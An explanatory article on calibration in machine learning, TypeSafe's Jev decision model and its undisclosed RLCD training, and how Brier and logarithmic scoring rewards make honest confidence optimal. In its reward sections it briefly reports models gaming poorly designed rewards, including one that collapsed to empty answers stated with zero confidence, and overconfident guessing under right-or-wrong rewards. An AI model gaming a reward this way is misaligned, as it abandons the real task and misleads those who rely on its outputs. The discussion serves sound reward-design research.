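# Reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, and whether calibration can be learned from synthetic data

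## What calibration is and why decisions depend on it

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the forecasts come true. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which it forecast a 70% chance of rain, and the same test applies to a machine learning model that attaches a confidence to each answer. In September 2026 the startup TypeSafe released Jev, a model that writes no text and returns only probabilities over answers the user has fixed in advance. TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), promised "calibrated probabilities" with every answer in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* and credited a new training method, reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions (RLCD). According to The Indian Express' *Meet Jev, the new AI model built to make decisions*, TypeSafe trained Jev only on synthetic data, meaning examples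 produced by a program or another model rather than collected from real use. In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) allowed that the training might work on TypeSafe's data but argued that this does not guarantee calibration on anyone else's.

### The definition and how to measure it

Take a statement that turns out true (Y = 1) or false (Y = 0). A model is calibrated if, for every probability p that it states,

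P(Y = 1 | stated p) = p

A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it assigns probability p, a share p come true. In Molas's example, about 70% of the emails to which Jev assigns a 0.7 probability of being spam should be spam. When a question has several possible answers, the condition usually applies to the answer the model ranks first. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct.

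Calibration is a property of groups of forecasts. An email either is spam or isn't, so a single forecast of 0.7 can't be calibrated or miscalibrated by itself. Calibration also depends on which cases are in the group, because the probability in the formula is taken over a distribution of inputs and outcomes. If the cases change, the left side of the equation can change even when the model's numbers stay the same, and Molas's objection rests on this.

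Nobody can check the condition exactly, because confidence is continuous and a finite test set may contain only one answer at 0.8137 and none at 0.8138. The usual remedy is to sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the average stated confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers against average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large dip may come from only a few answers.

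Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. For each bin, take the absolute gap between accuracy and average confidence, multiply it by the share of all answers that fall in the bin, and add up the results. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, half with confidence 0.9 and half with confidence 0.6:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Weight | Contribution to ECE |
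|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.00 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.10.

ECE depends on where the bins begin and end, so published figures that use different bins may not be comparable. Suppose 100 answers have a confidence of 0.65 and 75 are right, while another 100 have a confidence of 0.75 and 65 are right. With ten equal bins, the two groups fall in separate bins and the ECE is 0.10. With five, they share the bin from 0.6 to 0.8, the errors cancel, and the ECE is zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

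### Accuracy and discrimination are different things

A more accurate model can be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier of 1990s design with a 110-layer network on the same images. The newer network was right more often, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy.

Guo and colleagues traced part of this miscalibration to the training loss, which falls as the network puts more probability on the correct label. Once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident in them, and that extra confidence is not justified on new pictures. In one run, the share of wrong answers on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. They do not claim to have found the cause of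 miscalibration, but the run shows that you can't judge the quality of a network's probabilities from its accuracy.

A model can easily be calibrated without being useful. Suppose 30% of a company's incoming email is spam, and a model assigns every email a spam probability of 0.3. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero, but it is worthless as a filter because it gives spam and legitimate email the same probability. The model lacks discrimination, the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones.

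The common measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For confidence, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give 0.5, which is also what the constant forecaster gets. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability a calibrated model states would leave its AUROC unchanged but make the model badly underconfident.

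So a buyer needs both properties, and a low ECE alone is not enough. The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, reflects both. The constant forecaster in the spam example has an average Brier score of 0.21. Suppose a second model gives half the mail a 0.55 probability of being spam and the other half 0.05, and these match the actual shares of spam in each half. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is about 0.15 (lower is better). This sensitivity to both properties is one reason the Brier score is also used as a training reward.

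### Why a decision needs the number

Software that acts on a prediction gains something when the prediction is right and loses something when it is wrong. Call the gain b and the loss c, and let doing nothing be worth zero. If the probability of being right is p, acting is worth on average

p × b − (1 − p) × c

which is positive exactly when p exceeds c / (c + b). With b = 1 and c = 4, the threshold is 0.8.

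A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI uses Jev this way on a personal blog, with a line of code that responds when the estimated probability of spam exceeds 0.8. By the arithmetic above, 0.8 is the right cut-off for removing comments if the harm of removing a real comment is four times the benefit of removing a spam comment. The cut-off would be 0.5 if the harm and benefit were equal, and 0.99 if the harm were 99 times the benefit.

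Suppose an overconfident model assigns 0.85 confidence to each case in a batch but is right on only 60% of them. The program acts on every case, and the owner expects to gain 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 per case. The actual result is 0.60 × 1 − 0.40 × 4 = −1.0 per case, so over a thousand cases the owner loses 1,000 instead of gaining 250. Underconfidence also costs money, though less visibly. If a program declines cases assigned 0.7 confidence when 90% of them would have come out right, it gives up an average of 0.5 per case.

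The model from the table also does badly here, despite its modest ECE of 0.05. If its stated confidence of 0.9 were correct, acting on each of those answers would be worth 0.5 on average. Their true accuracy is 80%, so acting on them is worth nothing on average. The other half of its answers are well calibrated at 0.6, but that is below the threshold, so the program never acts on them. The average error over all answers can therefore be low even when all of the error is in the range where the program acts. Since a vendor doesn't know its customers' costs, a general promise of calibrated probabilities has to hold along the whole scale.

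Users with labelled examples can work around this. If the model ranks cases well, they can ignore its stated probabilities, try several cut-offs on those examples, and keep the best one. They can also recalibrate the model by fitting a simple function that converts its scores into the frequencies seen in their own data. Molas recommends recalibrating Jev and thinks a few hundred labelled examples can be enough. But he also says Jev's attraction is that it gives reasonable results before a user has collected any training data. Users without labelled examples can't test cut-offs or recalibrate, so they need Jev's probabilities to be calibrated already.

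The same need arises in automated systems that chain several models together, where one plans, another searches and a third acts. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that confidence determines whether a task in such a chain goes ahead, is referred to a person or stops. If one component is overconfident, its mistakes pass straight to the next.

### Three places to read confidence

A large language model (LLM) generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and computes a probability for every token it might produce next. The first way to measure its confidence in an answer is to multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets 0.36. This product tends to be lower for longer answers, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the probabilities instead, which here is about 0.71. Both figures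 measure how likely the model was to produce those words, which can differ a good deal from how likely the answer is to be true, because the model divides its probability between equally correct answers such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris".

Another method is to prompt the model for both an answer and the probability that it is correct. This works for almost any task and needs no access to the model's internals. However, the model generates this probability as text, just as it generates the answer, and the number changes with the wording of the prompt.

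Confidence can also be expressed as a probability for each of a fixed set of options. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and a proposed answer, offered the options "True" and "False", and measured the probability it assigned to "True". Their 52-billion-parameter model was quite well calibrated on this task. Jev's outputs also take this form. In Understanding AI's example, a comment made of random letters might get 0.98 for "Yes, spam" and 0.02 for "No". Because the options are fixed, probability isn't split among different phrasings of the same answer, and the model doesn't have to write its confidence as a separate number.

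These categories can overlap. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a hybrid method that stops the model just before it writes the first decimal of its confidence and averages over the ten possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. If the model puts 60% on a 9 and 40% on a 5, the method counts these as 0.95 and 0.55 and gets 0.79, whereas the written number alone would most likely begin with 0.9. Researchers also sample several answers to the same question and use the agreement among them as a measure of confidence.

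### What researchers have found in language models

This matters more because the different readings disagree, and training can change how well calibrated they are. After pre-training, the stage in which they learn to predict text, language models have fairly well-calibrated token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Companies then turn them into chat assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that human raters prefer, and calibration gets worse. Kadavath and colleagues found that the calibration of their own RLHF models looked very poor. On three evaluations, they could largely fix it with one adjustment, dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities. This flattens the distribution, so extreme confidences become more moderate.

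In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian and colleagues (2023) asked chat models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, to write down a probability next to each answer. Surprisingly, these written confidences were typically better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, so a user could get a better number by asking for it. The comparison was rough, though, because Tian and colleagues estimated the token probabilities from ten sampled answers per question, which can only yield steps of 0.1.

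Later work has not settled whether written confidence is better calibrated than token probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) ran five open models on each of four question-answering datasets. They held each answer, its written confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 when the same answers followed the prompt that had asked for both an answer and a probability. Token probabilities were too low in 18 of the 20 model-dataset combinations after the bare question, and too high in all 20 after the other prompt.

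Which kind of confidence was better also depended on the prompt, so a comparison that doesn't specify the prompt is of little use. By ECE, the winner changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, by margins too large to attribute to noise. On average, the written confidences did worse than the token probabilities in every context Kim and Kang tried (an ECE of 0.433 against roughly 0.3). By AUROC, the written confidences scored 0.702, ahead of the token probabilities after a bare question (0.568) but behind them after the full prompt (0.757). Their main models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so these averages don't overturn what Tian and colleagues measured on ChatGPT and GPT-4. But the shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

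Small chat models are especially bad at stating their confidence as a percentage. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence for over 90% of their answers, whether right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better than their stated confidence did. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer training method that scores a model on whether a checker accepts its answer, improved performance on decision tasks but still left the models extremely overconfident.

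Model developers mostly don't publish figures that would let outsiders track their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They offer this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activations of LLMs (the numbers a network computes while it processes text) contain a well-calibrated estimate of whether the answer is right. This estimate and the confidence the model writes lie along different, almost perpendicular directions in the activations. Reading the internal estimate and pushing the written number towards it substantially reduced calibration error. If this holds for LLMs generally, much of the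 overconfidence in written numbers is a failure to report information the network already has, and a reward aimed at the stated probability could train the model to report it.

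## What TypeSafe has disclosed about Jev and RLCD

TypeSafe released Jev in early access on 15 September 2026, after working on it in secret for two years. Diogo Almeida, Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng founded the company in 2024. Almeida had earlier helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a profile that accompanies a conference talk. Kumari's *What is Jev?* (2026) traces the name to the economist William Stanley Jevons and his paradox that more efficient use of a resource can lead people to use more of it. In keeping with that idea, TypeSafe set a low price of $0.042 per million input tokens and made output free. It opened general sign-ups on 20 September, paused them two days later because of demand, and resumed them on 27 September, according to Understanding AI's *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about*.

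TypeSafe has explained in some detail how to use Jev. It has explained much less about how it trained it.

### What goes in and what comes out

A request to Jev consists of a "state" and one or more questions. The state is the data that the questions are about, for example a customer's message and account details. Jev keeps no memory between requests, so the program must send the state each time, and Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* gives the standard limit as 64,000 tokens. The developer fixes the possible answers to every question in advance. TypeSafe's *Introduction*, the opening page of its documentation, lists three main question types:

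| Type | Example | What Jev returns |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which team should handle this message: billing, technical or sales? | The chosen option, the probabilities and a confidence value |
| Score | How frustrated is the customer, on this rubric? | A score, the probabilities and a confidence value |
| Noul | The customer is asking for a refund. | One number from 0 to 1, the probability that the statement is true |

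A question can have up to 255 options. According to *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng's (2026) review of 28 early papers on Jev and similar models, TypeSafe describes a two-stage procedure for long lists. Jev first scores the options independently and then makes an explicit choice.

Jev answers all the questions in a request separately and in parallel. Adding questions therefore barely changes the response time, which TypeSafe puts at 70 to 500 milliseconds, and a mistake in one answer can't affect the others. In one of TypeSafe's examples, Jev estimates whether a customer wants a refund, while ordinary code checks whether the customer is eligible and applies the refund limit.

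Isolation makes it harder to combine answers. Suppose Jev gives 0.8 to "the customer is asking for a refund" and 0.8 to "the customer is threatening to leave". Even if both numbers are perfectly calibrated, the probability that both statements are true could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8, depending on how often the two occur together. Multiplying the numbers gives 0.64, which is correct only if the statements are independent. A developer who needs the joint probability has to ask about it directly or measure on real cases how the two answers relate.

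Almeida writes that Jev "never makes type errors" and can't hallucinate. The first claim follows from the design. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) describes a typed decision model as one that gives each option i a score z and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_k))

The model assigns all the probability to the k options the developer supplied, so it cannot give an answer outside the list. The paper points out that this guarantee comes from how the output is built and is no evidence that the decisions are good. A model that scored the options at random would also never make a type error, or hallucinate, if that means inventing an answer nobody offered, but it could still send an angry customer to the sales team.

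### "Confidence" is not the probability of being right

The confidence value that comes with a Choice or Score summarises how concentrated the probabilities are, as AI Engineer explains. That is different from the probability that the answer is correct. Take two questions with four options each:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
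| Question 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Option A has a 50% probability in both distributions, but the first is more concentrated because two of its options have almost no probability. A common entropy-based measure, which runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for certainty, gives 0.43 for the first question and 0.10 for the second. TypeSafe may compute its value differently, but there is no reason to expect a measure of this kind to match the share of right answers.

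The rule from the previous section, to act when p exceeds c / (c + b), requires p to be a probability, so a program that uses Jev's confidence value as p will use the wrong cut-off. PromptQL's *How To Build a Jev Decision Workflow With No Engineering Help?* (2026) suggests acting automatically above a confidence of 0.85 and sending anything below 0.6 to a person. It advises testing these bands on labelled examples first. They may sort cases well enough, but 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of the automatic decisions will be right. Noul has no separate confidence value, so PromptQL suggests treating its middle range, say 0.4 to 0.6, as uncertain.

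Jev's probabilities are fairly coarse. According to Tang and Zheng, one study of 2.4 million answers found only two-decimal values from 0.01 to 1.00. Jev therefore can't report a risk of one in a thousand. If a developer's costs require a cut-off of 0.999, the program can act only when Jev returns 1.00.

### Where Jev is unreliable, by TypeSafe's account

TypeSafe recommends asking Jev for a "gut-check determination", a judgment that a knowledgeable person could make in a few seconds. For a startup pitch, it advises developers to ask separately about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation, then combine the answers with a formula in code, rather than ask Jev to rate the whole pitch.

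TypeSafe also lists Jev's weaknesses under the heading "jaggedness", meaning uneven ability across tasks. According to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026), TypeSafe warns that Jev can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can't Write a Sentence* reports two more weaknesses from the page on version 1.13. Jev loses accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts in steps, and its answers drift as irrelevant material builds up in the state. TypeSafe advises leaving sums and dates to ordinary code and sending only the data a question needs.

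Jev probably has trouble with multi-step questions because it returns its answer without writing out intermediate results. A language model can write these out and use them in its next step. Tang and Zheng cite earlier research in which restricting language models to bare answers reduced their performance on tasks that benefit from intermediate computation. Jev's architecture is secret, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

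It is useful of TypeSafe to publish the list, but for calibration the important thing is what happens to the probabilities on these tasks. A model that miscounts half the time is still calibrated if it gives those answers a probability of 0.5. If it gives them 0.95, a program will act on them, and the developer may not notice that a question involved counting at all. ("Has this customer complained more than twice?" looks like an ordinary yes/no question.)

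In a later post, *Jev*, TypeSafe announced version 1.14.0 and promised small improvements to everything, with the largest gain in multilingual support. It also revealed that version 1.13 could already process images. Developers can now switch on image input and longer contexts, and version 1.14.0 adds a question type called Box, which returns a rectangle around an object in an image. TypeSafe puts these features under settings labelled "danger zone" and does not guarantee them for production use. It warns that Jev does worse on images than on text and becomes less reliable as contexts grow longer.

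The update matters for anyone relying on published measurements, because every paper in Tang and Zheng's review that covers TypeSafe's hosted model and names a version used 1.13. TypeSafe planned to point the default name "jev-latest" to 1.14.0 within a week of the announcement and keep the old version available for a while. A developer who chose a cut-off using 1.13 should check it again before switching, because even a small improvement in accuracy can change how the probabilities relate to outcomes.

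### What the company says about RLCD

Almeida presents RLCD as an alternative to RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He writes that it optimises for "answers with epistemically honest probabilities on System One tasks". System One is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive judgement. From this we know the goal of the training, but not how TypeSafe decides whether an answer was right or how the reward depends on the probability Jev gave it.

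Almeida explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which is a weaker property than calibration. A model that is right on 60% of the answers it gives with 0.80 confidence, and 70% of those it gives with 0.99, fits this description but is badly overconfident. AI Engineer reports that RLCD aims for calibration in the full sense, where about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right, but this is a goal rather than a measured result.

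According to Botmonster Tech, TypeSafe has published no model card (a developer's usual account of how it built and tested a model), weights or public benchmark scores. The company has therefore provided no calibration results on data that outsiders could run themselves. Tang and Zheng add that the architecture, training data and reward are not public. TypeSafe says only that the architecture is new, a parallel sampler produces all the outputs together, and Jev is "neither small nor an LLM".

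Tang and Zheng observe that the public evidence isn't enough to separate the effects of Jev's size, data, architecture and training method. Even if Jev were very well calibrated, that would not show that RLCD was the reason. To show that, TypeSafe would have to train the same model on the same data with an ordinary correctness-only reward and compare the two, which nobody outside the company can do.

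The claim that Jev learned only from synthetic data has even less support. It comes from a report in The Indian Express, and TypeSafe's training data are not open to inspection. Synthetic data can also be made in very different ways. A program can derive the right answers from known rules, while a language model that labels cases can get them wrong. TypeSafe says in its post on version 1.14.0 that it does not train on customers' queries, even when customers let it use them to look for weaknesses. That rules out one source of real data, but not public datasets or examples labelled by people.

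### Agreement with large models is not accuracy

Almeida claims that Jev achieves "similar levels of intelligence" to existing language models on System One tasks, at a hundredth of the time and cost. TypeSafe's evidence comes from its own workflow evaluations. Tang and Zheng say these compare Jev's answers with the average answer of two frontier models.

Suppose the reference answers are right on 90 of 100 yes/no questions and Jev agrees with them on 92. Jev's accuracy could then be anywhere from 82%, if the references are right in all eight disagreements, to 98%, if they are wrong in all eight. Perfect agreement would give Jev the references' 90% accuracy. Scoring by agreement therefore penalizes a model for being right where the references are wrong.

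Agreement is even less informative about calibration. If two reference models give an average probability of 0.95 to a batch of statements of which 80% are true, a model that matches them perfectly is overconfident by 0.15. This example is realistic because chat models are often overconfident. Averaging the two models' probabilities helps when they make different mistakes, but it doesn't remove mistakes they share.

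Agreement with frontier models is still a useful measure. Many business workflows have no labelled answers, and a company thinking of replacing a frontier model with Jev can use the agreement rate to estimate how often its decisions would change. TypeSafe's use of two frontier models to grade Jev is not evidence that it used their answers to train Jev.

The company has since reported a test against real outcomes. Jack & Jill, a hiring marketplace, uses Jev to narrow 6,000 candidates for each role to 2,000, which a second model then evaluates more closely. According to AI Engineer's account of the case study, the marketplace first ran Jev and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on the same candidates for 150 roles. Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet, compared with 93.9% for Gemini, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jev cut the token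 cost by 88%. This is better evidence that Jev makes useful decisions than its agreement with another model, but it shows only how well Jev ranks candidates, not whether its scores are calibrated.

With version 1.14.0, TypeSafe also released some of its internal measurements, which compare Jev with open-weight models only. The company said it left out closed models because it guards its validation set closely and distrusts the data policies of the firms that host them. Since the validation set is private, nobody else can reproduce the comparison. TypeSafe told readers not to trust the numbers entirely, because they probably favour its own models, and to rely on their own tests.

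### A conjecture about the reward

TypeSafe hasn't published the reward, so outsiders have tried to guess it. Di Zhang conjectures that RLCD extends reward modelling, the part of RLHF in which a model learns to score answers from people's comparisons of them.

In ordinary reward modelling a rater compares two answers, i and j, and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score r and sets the probability of the choice to

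P(i beats j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j))

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices more probable. The Plackett–Luce model extends this to k options. It treats a ranking as a series of picks, each from the options still left, and multiplies their probabilities. If r_1 is the score of the option ranked first, r_2 of the one ranked second, and so on, then

P(ranking) = ∏ (m = 1 to k) exp(r_m) / (exp(r_m) + … + exp(r_k))

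With two options A and B, scored 2 and 1, A wins with probability 0.73. With a third option C, scored 0, the probabilities of coming first are 0.67 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.09 for C. The probability of the full ranking A, B, C is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49.

The first factor in the Plackett–Luce formula is the same softmax that typed decision models use, so a reward model trained this way could return probabilities over a fixed list, as Jev does. In Zhang's reconstruction, training also includes a Brier term, which pushes the probabilities towards calibration.

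The idea fits Almeida's background in RLHF and the form of Jev's output. Neither fact is strong evidence, because almost any modern classifier produces its probabilities with a softmax. Tang and Zheng list two open models that have the same kind of interface but need no rankings. Both combine a Brier term with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. The name RLCD is also slight evidence against Zhang's reading, though companies choose names for many reasons. Fitting scores to recorded comparisons is normally supervised learning, while in reinforcement learning the model produces outputs and training rewards the better ones.

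The training objective or code would show whether Zhang's account is right, and a description of the training examples would help a lot. If TypeSafe trained Jev on rankings or comparisons, the account would become much more plausible. If each example had just one correct option, the Plackett–Luce formula would reduce to its first factor, and fitting it would be the same as training an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy.

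Users could also run a partial test through Jev's public interface. If each option has a fixed score, adding C to the list doesn't change the ratio between A and B, which is about 2.7 to 1 in both cases above. Users could ask Jev the same Choice question many times with and without a third option, then compare the ratios, allowing for rounding to two decimals. If the ratios shifted systematically, Jev could not be giving each option a fixed score, and the simplest version of Zhang's account would be wrong. A more flexible version could still be right, because a network that reads the whole list at once may score A differently when C is present. Stable ratios would not confirm the account, since many other training methods could produce them. Imitations cannot help much either. Tang and Zheng's review includes a small open model called Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD, but it is a third-party replication of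 an RLCD-style objective, and its developers had no published reward to copy.

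## How a reward can make honest confidence the best policy

TypeSafe has not published its reward, but mathematics limits which rewards can train calibration at all. For language models, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) writes the goal of reinforcement learning as finding the parameters that maximise

E[R(y, y*)]

Here y is an output the model samples, y* is the reference answer and R is the reward. The average is over the training questions and the model's own samples. A model will learn to state honest confidence, meaning confidence equal to its chance of being right, only if doing so raises this average.

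### What a right-or-wrong reward teaches

The usual reward for training reasoning models is correctness-only: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence q. The expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and q doesn't appear in it. A lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model knew. "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 1% chance is worth making. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the paper that introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), argue that this encourages overconfident guessing.

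If the model writes its confidence as a number, the reward is the same for every number, so nothing pulls it towards honesty or away from it. It is worse if we read confidence from the probabilities with which the model picks its options. Take a group of cases that look alike to the model, where option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%. A model that picks A with probability s earns on average

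0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s

The honest value, s = 0.7, earns 0.58, but s = 1 earns 0.70, so the reward pushes the probabilities to 0 or 1. In *Narrow Decision Models*, a design for a typed decision model that serves a single organisation, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) therefore expect a model trained this way to be overconfident.

### The Brier score

To train confidence, the reward has to depend on it. The Brier score charges (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. The expected penalty is

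p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is the penalty due to uncertainty about the outcome, which is largest for a coin flip and zero for a certainty. It doesn't depend on the stated probability. The second term is the penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero only when q = p. Any other stated probability gives a worse expected score, so the Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule.

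For an answer with a true chance of 0.7:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Each answer is either right or wrong, but if similar answers have a 0.7 chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives the lowest average loss over many of them. Training therefore moves the model's stated confidence toward 0.7, even if the model is never given that number.

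Many sensible-looking scores don't make honest confidence the best policy. Suppose the penalty were the distance between q and the outcome instead of its square. At p = 0.7, the expected penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4q, which is 0.42 for an honest 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. Such a score would train the model to round every probability to 0 or 1.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score charges −ln q when the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. Its expected value is

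−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which holds only at q = p, so this score is strictly proper too. If the true chance is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.61 for stating 0.7 and 0.69 for stating 0.5. It is infinite for stating 1, because the model will sometimes be wrong.

The two scores differ most in how they treat confident errors:

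| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |

When an answer is wrong, raising the confidence in it from 0.99 to 0.999 barely changes the Brier penalty but adds 2.3 to the logarithmic one. The logarithmic score is therefore better for training a model to distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a thousand. It is also more sensitive to bad labels. If the model rightly gives high confidence to an answer that the training data mark as wrong, that one example can outweigh many correctly labelled ones. Antunes and colleagues train with the sum of both scores for this reason. The logarithmic part strongly corrects confident mistakes, and the bounded Brier part keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating.

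Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, point out another difference between the two scores when there are more than two options. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the correct option, while the Brier score depends on the probabilities given to all of them. Suppose the correct option gets 0.6. The logarithmic penalty is 0.51 however the other 0.4 is divided. The Brier penalty, summed over the options, is 0.32 if one wrong option gets all of the 0.4 and 0.24 if two wrong options split it evenly.

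### Adding a reward for being right

A proper score alone isn't enough for a model that also chooses its answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states its confidence honestly, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which is zero at both p = 1 and p = 0. A model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating confidence 0. Damani and colleagues tried using the Brier score as the only reward for a model they had already trained for accuracy. The model soon produced empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

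RLCR therefore adds the correctness reward back. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². Using the formula for the expected Brier penalty, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the best confidence is q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If one candidate has a 0.6 chance of being right and another has 0.3, the expected reward is at most 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns a reward of 0.

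This agrees with the theorem in the RLCR paper. For any answer, expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's true chance of being correct. Among answers whose stated confidence is accurate, the one most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward. The calibration term therefore does not reduce accuracy at the optimum.

RLCR's combined reward changes how much the model gains by improving. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.1 to the expected reward under correctness-only training, but only 0.03 under RLCR. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 also adds 0.1 under correctness-only training, but 0.17 under RLCR. The combined reward still has the right optimum, but it gives the model less incentive to improve on hard questions and more on questions it can nearly always answer.

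One can also derive the RLCR reward from decisions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, start from a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering has a positive average score exactly when p, the model's chance of being right, is above t, which is the same rule as for software deciding whether to act. The model learns from a single quiz only whether its chance is above or below t. Damani and colleagues make a similar criticism of rewards that give a fixed amount for abstaining.

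But suppose we add up the payoffs of quizzes with every possible t, and the model answers each quiz whose t is below its stated confidence q. Tan and colleagues prove that, for any positive weighting of the quizzes that keeps the total finite, the model does best by giving the best available answer and stating its confidence honestly. If the weight is 2(1 − t), the total is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. This reward therefore trains the model for many cut-offs at once, which is what a vendor needs if it doesn't know its customers' costs.

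### How a proper score can reward wrong answers

If we replace the Brier penalty with the logarithmic one, honest confidence is still best for any given answer, but the best answer no longer always wins. The expected reward for an honest answer becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with confidence 0, gets a reward of 0, so the model does better by deliberately giving such an answer. Tan and colleagues calculate that an honest attempt has a higher expected reward only when its chance of success is above about 0.648.

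Damani and colleagues give the general condition. Let λ be the reward for a right answer, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the penalties for stating p when the answer is right and when it is wrong. As p rises, the expected reward of an honest answer changes at the rate

λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

This must not be negative if better answers are always to earn more. (The printed proof has two sign errors, but its final condition is correct.) With the Brier score, the bracket is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. With the logarithmic score, the bracket is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. A larger λ narrows the range in which worse answers earn more, but no finite λ removes it.

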